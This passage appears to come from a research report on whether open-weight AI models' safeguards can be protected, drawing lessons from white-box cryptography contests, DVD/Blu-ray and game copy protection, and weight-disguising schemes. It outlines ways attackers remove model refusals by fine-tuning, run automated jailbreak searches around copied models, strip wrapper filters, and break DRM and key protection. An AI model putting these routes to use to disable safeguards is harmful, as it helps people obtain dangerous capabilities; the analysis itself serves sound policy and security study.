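| 100,000 | 33,333 | 1 |

These figures measure computation, not waiting time. A server that handles many ordinary requests at once does far less work per token than single-user speeds would imply, so running an encrypted model probably takes more than 10,000 times as much computation as running an unencrypted one.

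The extra cost could still be worth paying if it prevented a large enough disaster. Suppose a GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. Training the model then costs about $1 million, and a 300-fold slowdown costs users about $100 million. Removing a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth $1 billion. But the protection would stop only attackers who couldn't raise $1 million, since anyone else could train their own model. A 10,000-fold slowdown would cost users $3.3 billion without stopping any more attackers. Protecting a larger model would stop better-funded attackers, because it costs more to train, but it also costs more to run.

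Users would probably give up well before a 300-fold slowdown, since few would suffer the losses from such a disaster themselves. Running costs grow roughly with the number of weights, so at a tenfold slowdown, a protected model with eight billion parameters costs about as much to run as an unprotected one with 80 billion. If the law banned unprotected models of that size, most users could turn to an online service with no slowdown. Only people who had to run a model on their own machines would have much reason to accept a slowdown above about tenfold.

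## How has practical software obfuscation fared against skilled attackers?

Companies sell obfuscation that has no security proof but runs fast enough to be useful. It protects streaming services, mobile payments and cryptocurrency wallets on devices whose owners may be the attackers. It has a poor record of hiding cryptographic keys. Researchers have broken every published design for hiding a standard cipher's key, and contestants and researchers have broken all 265 programs entered in four public contests.

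### Hiding a key in lookup tables

Ciphers such as AES, the standard method of encrypting data, are public, and only the key is secret. White-box cryptography tries to hide the key inside a program, even from someone who can read and run the program.

The safest such program would be a table listing the output for every input. It would reveal no more than black-box access, because an attacker with that access could get any row by sending a query. But AES works on 128-bit blocks, so the table would need 2¹²⁸ rows, far more than anyone could store.

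In 2002 Stanley Chow, Philip Eisen, Harold Johnson and Paul van Oorschot proposed using many small tables instead. They split the cipher into simple steps, built the key into the tables and scrambled each table with random encodings. If *T* is the table for one step, and *f* and *g* are random reshufflings of its possible inputs and outputs, the program contains only

*T′* = *g* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹.

This undoes *f*, applies *T* and then applies *g*. The next table starts by undoing *g*, so the scrambling cancels out and the final result is correct.

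For example, suppose a step adds a secret digit *k* to another digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. In a plain table of the step's outputs, the entry for 0 is *k*, so anyone can read the secret. Suppose the designer instead reshuffles the outputs at random. For each possible *k*, exactly one reshuffling would produce the same scrambled table, so the table alone contains no information about *k*.

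However, the attacker has all the tables, and combining one with the next removes the encoding between them. In 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi used the structure of the combined tables to recover the key. Researchers kept proposing new designs until at least 2022, and others soon broke those too.

### Finding the key without reading the code

For some time, companies had a reason to think their own products were safer than the published designs. *White-Box Cryptography* (Bos, Hubain and colleagues, 2017) explains that the early attacks required knowledge of how a program represented its data, which could take a great deal of reverse engineering to get. *Hiding your White-Box Designs is Not Enough* (Teuwen, 2016) notes that many companies still sold "secure" white-box products based on secret designs, with ordinary code obfuscation on top.

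In 2016 Joppe Bos, Charles Hubain, Wil Michiels and Philippe Teuwen published differential computation analysis (DCA), an attack that did not need this knowledge. It adapts a method for attacking chips through their power consumption. The attacker records the data and memory addresses that the program uses while it processes many inputs. He then guesses a small part of the key, calculates what some intermediate value would be if the guess were right, and checks whether anything in the recordings varies with that value. With AES he can guess one byte of the key at a time, so a 16-byte key takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

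Small encodings protect poorly because a scrambled value often still correlates with the original. An attack that exploits this correlation broke most existing designs automatically.

Chip makers can defend against power analysis by adding randomness to the computation. This defense is much weaker in software, because an attacker who controls the machine can disable the source of random numbers. Bos and Michiels concluded that relying on software alone is risky for some uses.

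DCA is harder to use on long computations. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) calculates that recording a single 64-bit register for three seconds on a 3 GHz processor would take 72 gigabytes. An attacker facing a slow program may therefore have to find the relevant part of the code first, which requires some of the reverse engineering that DCA was meant to avoid.

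### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx contests are the nearest thing to a controlled test of white-box cryptography. The organisers started them partly because companies were relying on their own secret designs. Designers submit a C program with a hidden key, and attackers can download it immediately and try to extract the key. Participants don't have to reveal their identities or methods.

| Edition | What the programs did | Entries | Outcome | Longest survival |
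|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | All broken | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 24 broken during the contest, 3 afterwards | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | All broken | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | All broken | Almost 5 days |

The 2017 WhibOx contest had nearly 200 contestants, according to CryptoExperts' *WhibOx 2019*. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020), in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*, report 877 separate breaks, about nine per program, mostly by differential computation analysis (DCA). About 86 per cent of the programs lasted less than a day. Under the rules in WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), a program earned *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points for surviving *n* days, so the winner, with 406 points, lasted 28 days and the runner-up, with 78, lasted 12.

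In the 2019 WhibOx contest, new rules let faster and smaller programs gain points more quickly. Three programs survived, but Goubin and two colleagues later broke them all. Their work shows how designers had tried to stop differential computation analysis (DCA), and how each defence led to a new attack.

One defence, linear masking, splits a sensitive bit *x* into *n* shares:

*x* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*ₙ,

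where ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Any *n* − 1 of the shares reveal nothing about *x*, so the attacker has to find all *n* in his recording. If the recording has 1,000 points and there are five shares, he has about eight trillion combinations to try. But he can also treat the problem as a system of linear equations, which takes only about 250 million steps for each guess at part of the key.

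Non-linear masking makes the equations much harder to solve but leaves a correlation that DCA can find, so designers could combine the two kinds of masking and shuffle the order of the calculations. In response, Goubin and colleagues tracked which values the program multiplied together, which helped them identify shares of the same secret. The work then grew in proportion to *t*, the length of the recording, rather than *t*ⁿ. Adding shares had been the designers' main way of increasing the attacker's work, and it now made much less difference.

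### Why signatures fell faster

The 2021 contest switched to ECDSA, a message-signing method that cryptocurrencies use. The contest's programs could run for up to three seconds and occupy up to 20 megabytes. According to Barbu and colleagues, 37 attackers or teams took part, and automated attacks were enough to recover almost all the keys.

Some designers had made basic mistakes. About 32 per cent of the programs passed secret values unprotected to a public arithmetic library, where an attacker could read them. Many others failed because of a weakness particular to ECDSA. Ignoring some details, one part of a signature is

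*s* = (*e* + *rd*)/*k*,

where *e* is a fingerprint of the message, *r* is the other part of the signature, *d* is the secret key and *k* is a number that should be random and new each time. An attacker knows *e*, *r* and *s*. Two signatures with the same *k* give him two equations with two unknowns, which he can solve for the key.

Because attackers can disable randomness, designers normally calculate *k* from the message. If they choose a poor formula, different messages can produce the same *k*. Barbu and colleagues tried 32,896 messages on each program and broke 60 per cent of the programs by finding repeated values of *k*. A search for less obvious patterns in *k* broke 72 per cent, including some of the same programs. These attacks recovered keys without anyone understanding the obfuscated code, but they are better evidence about ECDSA and careless design than about obfuscation in general.

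Designers did somewhat better in 2024, although attackers still broke every program. According to WhibOx (2024), one team, mostly from Germany's federal information security office, broke 46 of the 47 programs and also designed the second-best entry. The security company IDEMIA designed the winning entry and finished second in attacking. Each team's attacking score equals the other's design score, which suggests that they broke each other's best programs.

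Commercial products could be stronger than these entries. The contests gave attackers the source code, whereas a company normally ships compiled code with further layers of protection. Designers also had to keep their programs fairly small, and some of them were inexperienced. But the attackers had only a few months and little financial incentive. The whole prize fund in 2024 was $2,000, while a criminal who attacks a payment system has much more to gain.

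### Copying the whole program

An attacker can copy a program that decrypts films to another machine and use it there without extracting its key. Cryptographers call this code lifting, and even a program that hides its key perfectly may be vulnerable to it.

One defence is to make the program accept scrambled inputs and return scrambled outputs. Another part of the application, or a remote server, scrambles the inputs and unscrambles the outputs, so a copy of the program is useless on its own. But if the code that does this is also inside the application, an attacker can look for it and copy it too.

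Designers can also make the program too large to steal easily. Some special-purpose ciphers use very large tables that an attacker cannot compress, and many of these ciphers remain unbroken. The size of the tables makes it harder for malicious software to copy the program off a phone without the owner noticing. But the tables work as a key, and nothing prevents the phone's owner from copying them.

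Neither defence helps much with an open-weight model, because the developer wants everyone to have a complete, working copy. The model's refusals are part of the file, so they remain when it is copied, but no company monitors the copy.

The attacker can also build the copied model into a larger program that automatically searches for jailbreaks and passes anything useful to a second model. He doesn't need to understand the weights to do this, just as a film pirate doesn't need to understand the decryption tables.

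Removing a wrapper's filter is code lifting too, since the attacker keeps only the part of the program that he wants.

### Obfuscating ordinary code

Most commercial obfuscation protects whole programs rather than just keys. In *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation*, Ajorian, Lavoie and Tschudin (2024) describe these techniques as widely used and at least partly effective. But the protection the techniques provide is unclear, because their designers have not defined precisely what attackers can do.

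Three techniques are common:

- Bogus control flow adds branches that never run. For example, a program might check whether *x*(*x* − 1) is even, which is true for every whole number *x*, and put meaningless code in the branch for odd results.
- Control flow flattening cuts the program into blocks and puts them in a loop that selects the next block, which hides the order in which they run.
- Instruction substitution replaces a simple operation with a longer equivalent, such as *a* − (−*b*) for *a* + *b*.

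An attacker can undo all of these obfuscation methods with enough work. The French security company Quarkslab did so on a short test function using symbolic execution, which follows a program's calculations as formulas instead of particular numbers. This still required considerable manual effort and expertise.

Ajorian and colleagues tried to give practical obfuscation a clearer security goal. Their method mixes the instructions of several programs so that an observer cannot tell which ones belong together. With *n* programs of equal length, two instructions chosen at random come from the same program about one time in *n*, and an attacker should not be able to do noticeably better than that. They assume the attacker only watches the program and does not alter it. Their method also leaves the contents of memory readable, including any private keys. It would not protect an open-weight model,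 because the weights are in memory and fine-tuning alters them.

### Language models as code analysts

If undoing obfuscation requires scarce expertise, automating that expertise makes obfuscation less useful. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025) tested eight commercial language models available in March 2025. The researchers work for Promon, a Norwegian company that sells protection for apps. They used the function Quarkslab had analysed, which does one of four simple calculations depending on the remainder when its input is divided by four.

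The models received the function as assembly code, a readable form of a processor's instructions. The researchers then rated how much help each model needed to recover the original, from 0 (none) to 5 (an expert's corrections were not enough). A dash means the model gave no useful answer.

| Model | Bogus control flow | Instruction substitution | Control flow flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
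| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1–2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| o1 | 3 | – | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 5 | 1–2 | 5 |
| o3-mini | 4–5 | – | – | – |
| Grok 2 | – | – | 1–2 | – |

Some mistakes were quite basic. GPT-4o did not recognise that the test on *x*(*x* − 1) always has the same result, and it wrote a program with a placeholder instead of the real calculation. GPT-4.5 analysed the test correctly but got one of the formulas wrong.

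Tkachenko and colleagues conclude that bogus control flow gives the least protection and flattening a moderate amount. But in their own ratings, most models needed less help with flattening, which suggests the opposite. They also treat the models' failures on the combined version as evidence that sophisticated protection still works against advanced models. That was reasonable in early 2025, but we can't infer from it how newer models would do. The study also tested how well models can read code, and a model that could run tools such as Quarkslab's might do much better.

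The results may also overstate the models' ability, because one short function cannot represent a commercial application with millions of instructions, and Quarkslab's published solution may have been in the models' training data. Still, the successes on single techniques show that some models could already do work that normally takes a specialist, at least on a small scale.

### From a hidden key to a safeguard

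The best parallel with a model's safeguard is an AES program that is only supposed to encrypt. Decryption uses the same key, so the program contains what its holder would need to decrypt, just as a model can contain dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share. Contestants who extracted AES keys gained the ability to decrypt, which the program did not offer.

But DCA and the attacks on ECDSA would not work directly on a model's safeguard, because they look for a key, which is a short secret with an exact value. An attacker can often recover a key in pieces and can check immediately whether he has the right one. A safeguard is spread over billions of weights and has no similar value to find.

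This does not necessarily make the safeguard harder to remove. An AES key is useless if one bit is wrong, but an attacker removing a safeguard may be satisfied with a model that still refuses occasionally. Many different changes to the weights could produce such a model, and the attacker can find one by fine-tuning, without understanding how the model works.

The overhead of protection is also very different. White-box designers can accept a much larger AES because the original program is small. Barbu and colleagues point out that the memory needed for encoded tables rises drastically with the complexity of the algorithm.

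Protecting a model with eight billion weights this way would take roughly 526 terabytes of tables, even on the optimistic assumption that one byte is enough for every intermediate value. Multiplying an input by a fixed weight takes a table of 256 bytes, or about two terabytes for all the weights. Adding two encoded numbers takes a table of 65,536 bytes, because it needs an entry for every pair. With roughly one addition per weight and separate encodings for each table, the additions would need another 524 terabytes. The protected model would be more than twice as large as the 224-terabyte encrypted version estimated earlier, and its security would depend on a method that researchers first broke in 2004.

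## How did copy protection fail, and where did it hold?

Film studios and game publishers have spent decades trying to control what customers do with the films and games they sell, with far more money at stake than in the white-box contests. None of the main systems for protecting films has kept copies off the internet. Games have a better record. A few weeks of protection can save a publisher about a fifth of its revenue from a game, and the Xbox One console lasted more than 12 years before anyone publicly broke its core defences.

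### The key is in the customer's player

A customer who buys a film also owns the player that holds the key to it. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, the security specialist Schneier (1999) argued that a better cipher would not solve this problem. A program that plays a disc on a home computer has to put the key and the decrypted film in the computer's memory, where the owner can look for them. Companies that made such programs were supposed to disguise the decryption code, but Schneier thought this only delayed hackers by a couple of weeks. He accepted that the scheme would work if decryption and display took place inside tamperproof hardware, but he considered such hardware largely a myth.

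The table shows how long some well-known systems lasted.

| System | Launch | First public break | What failed | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVD films) | 1997 | September 1999 (about 2 years) | Hackers took keys from a software player, and the cipher was weak | Lawsuits, and a new system for the next type of disc |
| AACS (HD DVD and Blu-ray films) | April 2006 | December 2006 (8 months) | Users found keys in the memory of software players | Revoked keys, compulsory updates and legal letters |
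| HDCP (the link from player to screen) | 2000 | 2001 in theory; master key published in 2010 | All device keys came from one master table | Legal threats, and a new version with standard ciphers |
| Widevine (streaming) | Bought by Google in 2010 | By January 2019, for the software-only version | A researcher recovered a key from a white-box cipher | Updates, and lower picture quality on devices without hardware protection |
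| Denuvo (PC games) | September 2014 | December 2014 (3 months) | Crackers defeated the checks in one game at a time | New versions and, in 2026, a lawsuit |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 (3 years) | A hardware attack, followed by the loss of Sony's signing key | Updates and a lawsuit |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 (12 years) | Brief voltage drops made the chip skip security steps | No update can fix it, but it affects only the original model |
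| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 (1 year) | The permanent start-up code had a flaw | A corrected chip in new consoles |

How long copy protection lasts depends on demand for the material as well as the strength of the system. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, points out that many early systems lasted for months or years because few people wanted the material they protected. Hackers broke DVD copy protection soon after better compression, larger hard drives and faster connections made it practical to share films.

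### CSS: a quick and cheap failure

The film studios did not want to release films in digital form until they had some protection against copying. According to *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, consumer electronics and computer companies helped the studios develop the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996. Manufacturers of DVD players paid a fee for the keys and promised to keep them secret.

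In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys and the decryption method from a licensed software DVD player. He seems to have wanted to play DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. His program, DeCSS, copied a film to the user's hard drive with almost no loss of quality.

CSS's designers planned for a leaked key. Each disc had its own disc key, which the studio encrypted once with each of 409 player keys. If hackers extracted one player key, the studios could leave the copy encrypted with that key off future discs, so the key would not open them.

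This plan depended on the other keys staying secret. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed that they would not. The designers had limited CSS keys to 40 bits to comply with US export rules, which allows about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) keys. That was already too few to be secure, and flaws in the cipher cut the work to about 34 million (2²⁵) steps. Stevenson's program recovered a disc key in under 18 seconds on a home computer, using only information on the disc. He also showed that anyone with one working player key could work out the others. The studios could not revoke them all, because honest customers' players would then have stopped playing new films.

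Schneier said the cipher was weak partly because the industry designed it in secret, without review by outside cryptographers. But a strong cipher would not have stopped Johansen, who took his keys from a player.

### AACS: a long contest over keys

The companies behind Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD learned from some of these mistakes. Their Advanced Access Content System (AACS) used AES with 128-bit keys and had a much better way to revoke keys.

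Each AACS player has a set of secret device keys, and each disc has a table called a media key block. A valid player combines the two to calculate the disc's media key, which it needs to unlock the film. If someone extracts a player's device keys, the AACS consortium can issue a new block that doesn't work with them. New discs made with that block will not play on the compromised player.

The consortium could have given each valid player its own entry in the block, but there would have been millions of entries. AACS instead arranges the players like the leaves of a tree in which every branch splits in two. Each entry covers a group of players, consisting of everything below one branching point *i* except whatever is below a lower point *j*. A single entry can therefore cover every player in the world except one. If the consortium has revoked *r* players, it needs at most

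2*r* − 1

entries, however many valid players there are. Revoking a million players would take up to two million entries. At 16 bytes each, they would occupy about 32 megabytes, a tiny part of a 25-gigabyte disc.

Attackers exploited weaknesses in the software players without breaking the cipher. In July 2006 users found that the Windows print-screen function could capture perfect still pictures from a film. In December a programmer who called himself muslix64 released a program that could copy a disc if the user supplied the film's key. Others found such keys by inspecting the memory of running players. By February 2007 they had a "processing key" that worked on every disc released up to then.

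In April 2007 the consortium revoked the device keys of two popular programs, PowerDVD and WinDVD. Their users had to install an update before they could play new films. The contest then continued with each version of the media key block:

| Version | First discs | Broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
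| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Same day |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

The last two versions may not have protected films for as long as the table suggests, because their dates show when enthusiasts published the keys. The dates for versions 7 and 8 come from SlySoft, which sold a copying program and did not reveal how it worked. The consortium can tell from a published key which player to revoke, but it learns much less from a company that keeps its keys secret. SlySoft claimed that revocation would not affect its program at all.

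Revocation also protected only future discs. A disc sold in 2006 still has its original key block, so the keys that opened it in 2007 will always open it. The consortium kept issuing new blocks into the 2020s, and for 4K discs on computers it turned to keys held in Intel chips.

### One copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues argued that even a much stronger system would not stop copying. They used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share files, from peer-to-peer networks to discs that friends lend each other. Their argument has three assumptions:

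- Some users will be able to copy anything that a company distributes widely.
- People will copy things if they can and if the things interest them.
- Fast connections link those people.

Making the first copy may take an expert, but making later copies does not. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and concluded that copy protection would have to be perfect to work.

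The first assumption is easy to accept for a popular product. Suppose that *N* people have it and that each has an independent probability *p* of breaking the protection and sharing the result. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If three million users each independently have a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the protection, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 per cent. If the protection is ten times harder to break, so that each user's chance is one in ten million, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 26 per cent.

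Biddle and colleagues also considered "break once, break everywhere" systems, such as CSS, in which what a hacker learns from one player works on all the others. A better system limits each break to one device. That helps a company whose customers would each have to break their own device, but it doesn't help a film studio, because one person can copy a film and share it with anyone.

The argument depends on how well people can share. If users formed small, isolated groups, even weak protection would work well, because each group would need its own expert to break it. Biddle and colleagues doubted that groups would stay isolated, since most people belong to several. They also excluded military and industrial secrets from the argument, since these go to only a few people whom the owner can identify.

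DVDs protected by CSS were a huge commercial success, and Biddle and colleagues advised companies to compete with pirates on price and convenience. Strong protection could reduce sales by making the legal product less useful than the pirated one.

### Recording what the screen shows

A pirate can also record the film as it plays, without breaking the encryption. Biddle and colleagues noted that a television subscriber could do this in 2002 with a video-capture card costing about $100. The print-screen trick against AACS likewise captured the picture after a licensed player had decrypted it.

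The industry responded by encrypting the picture all the way to the screen with Intel's HDCP. But HDCP calculated every device's keys by adding up numbers from one secret master table. Cryptographers pointed out in 2001 that the keys of about 40 devices would provide enough equations to work out the whole table, and someone published the table in 2010. Even without this flaw, a viewer could have filmed the screen, although the copy would have been worse.

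A game can't be copied by recording it, because a video shows only one route through the game and a person who wants to play needs the program. Biddle and colleagues thought programs were also easier to protect than films because a publisher can tie a program to one computer just by stopping people from altering it, whereas a film's publisher also has to hide a key. Even so, they observed that hackers had broken every software protection system in use by 2002.

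### What a few weeks are worth

Denuvo, which first appeared in the football game *FIFA 15* in 2014, shows how much a publisher can gain from protection that will eventually fail. It adds checks to a game's code that detect tampering and confirm that the player has a licence. Denuvo also identifies the customer's hardware, limits activations and periodically contacts a server, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Breaking it took unusual skill and a lot of free time, and crackers had to repeat much of the work for each game.

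William Volckmann, of the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue publishers lose when Denuvo copy protection is cracked. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, comparing cracked games with those that were still protected. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a publisher about 20 per cent of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5 per cent. Heise's *Games* reports that a crack after 12 weeks made practically no difference. Volckmann suggested that publishers could then remove Denuvo, which many customers dislike, at little cost.

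A game that would have earned $50 million without a crack would lose $10 million if cracked in the first week and $2.5 million if cracked after six weeks. Delaying the crack would therefore be worth $7.5 million, minus Denuvo's fee and any sales lost to customers who avoid games that use it.

These are estimates, because publishers rarely release sales figures and Volckmann had to infer sales from the number of user reviews and players. Press reports also differ on the average loss. Heise gives 15 per cent (with a median of 20) and Slashdot gives 19. But the pattern is plausible, because most games earn much of their money soon after release.

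### Denuvo in 2026

Denuvo lost much of this advantage in 2026, when pirates found a way to bypass it without removing it. They installed a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs underneath Windows, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return false results, so that Denuvo treated the copy as genuine.

TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that pirated copies of new games, including *Resident Evil Requiem*, appeared within hours of release instead of weeks. Maruccia writes in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that every known Denuvo game, apart from a few virtual-reality titles, now has a crack or a bypass. That claim relies on a list kept by an online piracy community, so it may somewhat overstate the pirates' success.

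But the bypass requires users to switch off important Windows security features and give a stranger's software complete control of their computer, and it runs poorly on many Intel machines. These drawbacks may lead some people who would have used an ordinary crack to buy the game instead.

Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, said it was working on new versions to counter the bypass. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* mentions an unconfirmed claim that some games would have to contact a server every 14 days. The requirement would make piracy harder, but it would also inconvenience paying customers and might leave them with unusable games if the servers closed.

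### Why one console lasted 12 years

The maker of a games console has much more control than the maker of a PC, because it designs the chips and decides what software will run. At start-up, a small program stored permanently in the chip checks the digital signature on the next program before running it. Each program then checks the next, ending with the game.

A single flaw has been enough to break a console's copy protection. Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with ECDSA, which needs a new random number for each signature, but it used the same number every time, and this exposed its secret key. The same mistake later exposed the keys of many WhibOx entries. The Nintendo Switch had a flaw in its permanent start-up program, so Nintendo could fix it only in consoles it had not yet made.

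The Xbox One, launched in November 2013, avoided both kinds of mistake for more than 12 years. Pure Xbox (2026) credits improvements over earlier Xbox consoles that Microsoft engineer Tony Chen described in a 2019 talk on his team's work. The researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the console's protection in March 2026. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Gaasedelen could not see what was happening inside the chip and had to develop new tools to find out. He then interrupted the power supply twice at precisely chosen moments, so that the chip skipped a security step and later ran his code. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, finding the right timing takes between about 100,000 and several million restarts.

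The attack targets the chip itself, so Microsoft cannot fix it with an update. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that it affects only the original model and is impractical for widespread use. The attack also requires physical access to a console, so in Biddle and colleagues' terms, breaking one console does not break them all.

Console makers can also require the latest system software for new games and online play, which gives them regular opportunities to fix mistakes. They can ban modified consoles from online services. A copied game is of little use on an ordinary console, which runs only software that the maker has signed.

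Microsoft may also have had fewer skilled people trying to break the Xbox One. From 2016, owners could pay a small fee to run their own software on it, and many of its games were available on PCs, which were easier to attack. Twelve years without a public break is strong evidence that the design was good, but it doesn't show how many experts tried to break it.

### What the law added

Copyright owners also relied on the law. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to implement an international copyright treaty. The act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It also bans distributing tools made mainly for that purpose.

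Hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS by the end of 1999, and some refused to remove it when the film studios wrote to them. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Corley published a hackers' magazine and had posted the program on its website. He argued that the US constitution protected computer code as speech. The Second Circuit upheld an order that barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to other sites that did.

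The studios won in court, but anyone who wanted DeCSS could still get it. Schneier had predicted this in 1999. A hacker can work anonymously or in a country where reverse engineering is legal, and prosecuting him does not take the tool away from people who already have it. Schneier expected legal threats to slow the spread of such tools and keep them out of mainstream software. The AACS consortium had even less success in 2007, when it demanded that websites remove a 16-byte processing key. Users of the news site Digg kept posting the key until its managers stopped deleting it.

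Legal action has worked better against people and companies that have something to lose. Biddle and colleagues observed that lawsuits effectively closed central music servers and then Napster, a file-sharing service that relied on a central index. In September 2026, VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported a lawsuit against Voices38, one of the few people still removing Denuvo's code entirely. Ten days later, Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026) reported that DenuvOwO, the main group behind the hypervisor bypasses, was giving up after Irdeto asked a court to help identify Voices38. The lawsuit seems to have stopped the group while Irdeto was still trying to block the method, although the bypasses the group had already released remain available.

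These laws can also deter people who look for weaknesses in order to fix them. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated software for protecting digital music, was threatened with legal action if he presented his findings.

It is unclear whether the DMCA would apply to a model's safeguards, because an open-weight developer gives everyone access to the weights and often permission to modify them. A new law could require websites that host models to remove versions without safeguards. Casual users would then have more trouble finding them, but a criminal planning a serious attack could get one elsewhere. The law would also need an exception for researchers who test safeguards by trying to remove them.

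### How far the comparison with weights holds

A released model resembles a DVD in that its developer cannot change copies that people already have. The AACS consortium could protect its next film with new keys, because films made in 2008 had to play on equipment it could still revoke. A developer can withhold the next model or protect it better, but the old one will keep working on any suitable computer. An online check would give the developer some control only if the model could not run without it. Otherwise, a user could delete the check, as with any other wrapper.

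The argument that one copy is enough applies to weights at least as strongly as to films. An eight-billion-parameter model is about 16 gigabytes, smaller than many Blu-ray films, and people can share most modified models openly because they are legal. Console makers can limit the value of a copied game by controlling the machines that run it, but a model this size runs on general-purpose computers, and nobody controls all of those.

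Distilling a model from its outputs is like recording a film from the screen. But model developers have an advantage that film studios never had, because a film has to show every customer everything it contains, whereas a model's refusals keep locked knowledge out of the copy.

An attacker may also find it harder to tell whether he has succeeded with a model than with a disc. A pirate knows he has broken a disc's protection when the film plays. Someone who removes a model's refusals sees immediately that it answers, but he may not know whether the answer is correct. He can test a computer program by running it, but testing instructions for making a pathogen may take a laboratory, materials and months of work, and a mistake could be dangerous. This is an obstacle for an amateur, but less of one for an expert, who can test the altered model on questions whose answers he already knows and then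 share it with others.

A safeguard against catastrophe also has to meet a stricter standard than copy protection. A publisher is satisfied if most customers pay, even if a few experts never do, but the safeguard has to stop the few downloaders who want to cause serious harm. They are likely to be more determined than someone who wants a free game, and less worried about lawsuits or risky software.

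Finally, delay is worth less against a danger that does not fade. Volckmann's figures fit a simple rule in which the loss from a crack halves about every three weeks. If *L* is the percentage of revenue that a publisher loses when a crack appears *w* weeks after release, then approximately

*L* = 20 × 2^(−*w*/3).

This gives 5 per cent after six weeks and just over 1 per cent after 12, so a six-week delay prevents three quarters of the loss. Some risks from AI models may fade in a similar way. For example, if a model can find flaws in existing software, a delay of a few weeks would let defenders use it first and fix the most serious flaws.

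Knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not become harmless within weeks. If the risk from an unlocked model stayed constant for five years, until other sources made the same knowledge available, a six-week delay would prevent only 2.3 per cent of the expected harm. To prevent three quarters of it, as six weeks of protection does for a game, the safeguard would have to last three years and nine months.

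## What happened when researchers disguised or hardened network weights?

General obfuscation is far too slow for a language model, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to protect weights. Some disguise the weights with simple algebra, and others rearrange a model so that fine-tuning breaks it. Both approaches leave the model's answers almost unchanged, but an informed attacker can undo either with few resources. Models resist attacks for longer if they were never trained on the dangerous material, though how much longer depends heavily on how testers attack them.

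### Disguising weights with algebra

Some companies want a model to run on a customer's phone or computer without letting the customer copy it. They could run the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's owner, but TEEs are slow and have little memory. Designers therefore leave the matrix multiplications, which are most of the computation, to the machine's ordinary graphics processor. They give the processor only disguised weights, and the TEE corrects its results.

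Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights. To get each output, the processor multiplies the inputs by the weights in one column and adds up the results. The designer multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, and then swaps the columns:

| | Original weights | Disguised weights |
|---|---|---|
| First column | 1, 3 | 10, 20 |
| Second column | 2, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Outputs for the inputs 1 and 2 | 7, 10 | 50, 14 |

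The processor returns 50 and 14. The TEE swaps them back and divides by 2 and 5, which gives the original outputs, 7 and 10. If *x* is the row of inputs, *W* the weights, *D* the scaling and Π the reordering, then

(*xWD*Π)Π⁻¹*D*⁻¹ = *xW*.

White-box cryptography scrambles its lookup tables in much the same way, but here the final unscrambling happens in hardware the attacker is not supposed to be able to read.

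Designers can also hide weights by adding numbers to them, which is known as masking. Suppose they add 3 to both original weights in the first column and 4 to both in the second. For the inputs 1 and 2, the processor then returns 16 and 22. The mask added (1 + 2) × 3 = 9 to the first result and (1 + 2) × 4 = 12 to the second, and the TEE subtracts these to get 7 and 10 again.

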